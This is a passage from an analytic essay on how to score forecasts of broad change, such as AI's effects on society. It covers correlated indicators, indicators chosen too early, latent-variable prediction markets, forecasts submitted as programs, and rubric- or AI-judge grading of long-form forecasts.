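Ben takes a risk by claiming that the signs are linked. His average penalty is 1.13 if he is right, compared with Ana's 2.08, but it is 3.27 if the signs are independent.

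Ana and Ben tie because the organiser scores the questions separately, and asking for a joint forecast fixes that. The believer and the sceptic gave a small part of a joint forecast when they estimated the chance that all four of their predictions would come true. The believer's estimate was 35%, about twice the 18% chance if the four predictions had the same individual probabilities but were independent.

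Full joint forecasts soon become impractical, since ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations. A simpler option is to ask how many of the indicators will occur. Ana would give "three out of three" 12.5% and Ben 45%, so the penalties if all three occur are the same as before. Forecasters can also update as the questions resolve. After one indicator occurred, Ben would raise his forecast for the next to 93%, while Ana would stay at 50%. If the next one also occurred, Ben's Brier score on it would be 0.004 and Ana's 0.25. With either method, as with forecasts of whole paths, an organiser would need many sets of indicators to tell skill from luck.

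The usual advice on choosing questions works against this repair. Karger and colleagues want indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other, and Bosse and colleagues want questions to be as uncorrelated as possible, so that luck on related outcomes doesn't decide who wins. But if three indicators each have a correlation of r with the outcome, the average correlation among them must be at least

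(3r² − 1) / 2

For r = 0.9, that is about 0.7. Indicators that closely track a broad change must move together, so an organiser who avoids correlated questions will get weaker indicators.

### Indicators chosen too early

The sample questions about China show how reasonable indicators can go wrong. China did not take Itu Aba in 2020, and its economy grew by only about 5% in 2023, so both answers pointed away from "Triumphant China". Yet in 2025 China won concessions from the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, a source of power that none of the three questions covered. Also, in March 2025 the US government put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave, so China's state television could overtake it without gaining viewers. A full cluster would have had more questions, but it would have covered rare earths only if someone had thought to include them.

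People are often poor judges of what will matter. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of events around them. According to *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, intelligence analysts do well when they extrapolate from the present but do little better than chance on wholly new developments.

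AI indicators can age quickly. Karger and colleagues describe a cluster for a scenario in which AI disrupts office work by about 2040. It uses three warning signs that experts picked in 2015, long before chatbots were widely used. Their own sample tree from 2022 included a 50% chance that AI would score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. SWE-bench Verified, which AI Digest and the *AI 2027* team later used to measure programming ability, did not exist in 2022. Karger and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to check whether people are choosing indicators well.

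Open-ended questions help when forecasters can foresee the topic but not the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained AI models on about 50,000 questions without lists of possible answers. One example is which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in. The forecaster names an answer and gives a probability q that it is right. The score, where higher is better, is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Someone who believes their answer has a probability p of being right expects 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. Forecasters therefore expect to score best when they report their true belief, and they can also raise their score by thinking of an answer that nobody else had considered. But a question about government shareholdings does not help if the important change has nothing to do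 with shareholdings.

Organisers can also add indicators as the change takes shape. New indicators can test only later forecasts, though, and a team that replaces a disappointing measure may be protecting its theory. *AI 2027* showed this risk when its team doubted the salience measure they had used. Organisers could reduce the risk by setting dates in advance for adding indicators and never removing any.

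### Links that stay unscored

Conditional trees leave the links between indicators and extinction unscored until the ultimate question resolves. For a concept like readiness or disempowerment, which nobody measures, that question may never resolve. The original broad forecast has a bigger problem, since nobody can score any part of it. Splitting it at least shows which part remains a matter of argument, but readers may mistake a good score on the indicators for proof of the broad claim.

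Some of the gaps between indicators and concepts are much easier to close than others.

| What forecasters score | What they can miss | Could another question catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | A state that stops just short of a bomb | Partly, using disputed estimates of fissile material |
| Work hours assisted by AI | Work that AI does without people | Yes, for example from spending on AI agents |
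| Share of people naming AI as the top problem | Growing worry that still ranks below the cost of living | Yes, with a survey about worry |
| Eight questions about AGI readiness | Whether the world is ready | No, because nobody measures readiness |
| Warning signs of extinction by 2030 | How far the signs change the risk by 2100 | No, not until the outcome is known |

### What is easy to resolve

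Bosse and colleagues' AI system drafted 14,073 questions, and 1,499 passed the checks for quality, clarity, resolvability and duplication. The researchers treat clear resolution as a primary quality of a good question and relevance to decisions as a secondary one. That suits their purpose of comparing AI forecasters, but it would be a poor way to choose questions about the future of institutions. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions and found 25 resolvable but trivial or uninteresting.

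Short deadlines can also hide slow change. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". A tournament full of such questions could make it look as if nothing was changing even while every institution was moving towards its goal.

An event's probability is also a poor guide to its importance. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that the chance of Vladimir Putin giving up power within two years doesn't tell us what his departure would mean for relations with the United States. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by a RAND and Metaculus team, calls narrow questions "not that useful in isolation". *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, says decision-makers often can't tell whether a rigorous question is relevant to their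 choice.

Karger and colleagues propose a test for weeding out irrelevant questions. It compares people's forecasts of a later outcome if an event A happens with their forecasts if it doesn't:

Evidence ratio = |average forecast if A − average forecast if not A| / (ε + average spread)

The spread is the standard deviation of people's answers in each case, and ε is a small constant. In the sample tree, the chance of global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI passes the APPS threshold and 10% if it does not. If the spread were 10 points in both cases, the ratio would be about 3.5. The growth forecast stays at 15% whether or not the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, so that question's ratio is zero.

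The ratio removes trivial questions, but it also rewards agreement, so a question can score well because everyone shares the same mistaken assumption. It can only rank questions that someone has managed to write, so organisers should also publish the important claims they could not turn into questions, as Foretell did when it listed predictors that had no metric.

### Betting on a hidden quantity

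Latent-variable markets are meant to restore the broad concept to the forecast by treating it as a hidden quantity that affects all the indicators. *Latent variables for prediction markets*, a 2023 guide by the LessWrong user tailcalled, uses the example of AI learning to code better than people. The indicators could be a benchmark result, a win in a programming competition, a declaration on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, and a halving in the number of human software engineers. A benchmark result is an early warning of practical change if these events tend to happen together, but otherwise it may mean very little.

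In the simplest version, the hidden quantity y has a few possible states, and the indicators are related only through it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(y) × P(x₁|y) × … × P(xₙ|y)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the indicators' outcomes, and the sum covers every possible state. Ben's forecast fits this model exactly. He thinks "broad change" and "no broad change" are equally likely, and that each sign has a 96.5% chance of appearing in a world of broad change and a 3.5% chance otherwise. With ten indicators, a two-state model needs 21 numbers, compared with 1,023 for a full joint forecast.

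Traders can bet on the hidden state or on its link to an indicator. An expert on benchmarks, for example, could estimate how soon AI would pass a particular test after it began to code better than people, without knowing when it would begin to do so. When the indicators resolve, the market pays each trader according to how much they improved the logarithmic score. Someone who had moved the market from Ana's forecast to Ben's would gain 1.28 if all three signs appeared and lose 2.01 if only one did.

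The hidden quantity is whatever makes the indicators move together, which may not be the target concept. If a recession lowered workers' share of income and led agencies to dismiss the officials who check AI's decisions, traders could mistake the recession for disempowerment. tailcalled recommends at least three indicators, and preferably many more, because two cannot show which is more closely tied to the hidden quantity. But extra indicators won't help if they all respond to the same wrong cause.

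There is little evidence about how such markets would perform. tailcalled built a demonstration and offered up to $10,000 to help bring the idea to a real platform, but in a later review was still writing about what would happen "if this ever gets implemented". By then tailcalled was less enthusiastic and suspected that tracing outcomes to their causes was more useful than collecting forecasts. Another reviewer liked the idea but warned that betting would take more effort, when many Metaculus questions already get no more than a few dozen forecasts.

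### Forecasts written as programs

A scorable function is a program that a forecaster submits instead of a number. For example, it might take a year and the share of work hours that AI assists, and return the probability that officials will catch most planted errors. When the year ends, the organiser enters the actual share and scores the program's answer with an ordinary rule such as the Brier score.

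This separates mistakes about a condition from mistakes about its effects. A forecaster may expect AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2028 when the true figure is 20%, but still understand how AI assistance affects checking. Scoring the function gives the forecaster credit for that understanding. The same method would have suited John Mearsheimer's prediction of war in Europe, which assumed that NATO would dissolve. He could have submitted one forecast for a Europe with NATO and another for a Europe without it, although only the first could have been scored, because NATO survived.

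Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and Numerai, a hedge fund that collects trading models from the public, already score submitted programs on specialised tasks. Applying this format to general forecasting is harder, because most forecasters rely on judgment that they would struggle to write as code. Someone might expect life expectancy to rise steadily and then jump by three years when researchers cure cancer, but a program would also have to specify when the jump happens and how uncertain its size and timing are. Language models can help write such programs. They may also make submitting programs unnecessary, since people could ask a model for a forecast under any conditions and score the model itself.

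### Grading a long forecast

An essay can explain how a forecaster thinks many changes fit together. Chandak and colleagues left long-form forecasts out of their work because "it is unclear how to grade these". Their questions usually had answers of one to three words, and AI is good at checking whether two names match. In their manual checks, the AI's grading was right at least 95% of the time.

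Weather reports offer a partial model. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) and *WeatherSyn* (2026) both describe AI systems that write them, and both grade the results by extracting individual claims and checking each one. A common measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of a report's claims that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the important facts it covers. Suppose a report about AI makes 16 claims, 12 of them come true, and these cover 12 of the 30 developments that turn out to matter. P is 0.75, R is 0.4, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.52. A report with only a few safe claims would have high precision but low recall.

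Weather forecasts can be checked against an agreed record, but for AI's effects on society, someone would have to write the list of 30 developments, and a different list could change the grade. Extracting claims from an essay also decomposes the forecast, but only after it has been made. Graders in 2035 will know what form the change took, so they can look for parts of the essay that nobody in 2026 would have turned into a question. They could also use that knowledge to favour essays they already agree with.

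Graders can use a rubric, a list of criteria, for qualities that individual claims don't capture. In *Zephyrus-R1*, an AI judge rates each report on six criteria, and the overall grade is the average. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) point out in *ExecRubrics* that rubrics usually add up weighted criteria and therefore handle dependencies between them poorly. The same problem made Ana and Ben tie. They instead write the rubric as a program, which could include a rule such as "if the forecast gets the direction of change wrong, give no credit for detail". Dhole and colleagues tested the method on three collections of long answers, none of which were forecasts.

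AI judges often agree with people. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), people and AI models rated the reasoning behind forecasts of 170 events from 1 to 5, and over 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the AI's. That is a lenient standard, since a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every rating from 2 to 4. *WeatherSyn* relied less on absolute ratings and had four AI models rank 144 reports against each other, after which three experts corrected the rankings.

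A convincing argument can still lead to a bad forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) graded AI models' predictions separately from the scientific plausibility of their written proposals, and its title gives the main finding. An essay's grade should therefore depend mostly on what happened. If the essay is about AI's influence over people, using AI judges also brings back the problem of influenced judges.

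Most essays do not give probabilities, so a grader cannot tell a lucky guess from a justified belief or penalise overconfidence properly. Forecasters could attach a probability to every claim, but that would turn the essay into a list of separate questions. They would also have to state how the claims depend on each other, or Ana and Ben would get the same score again.
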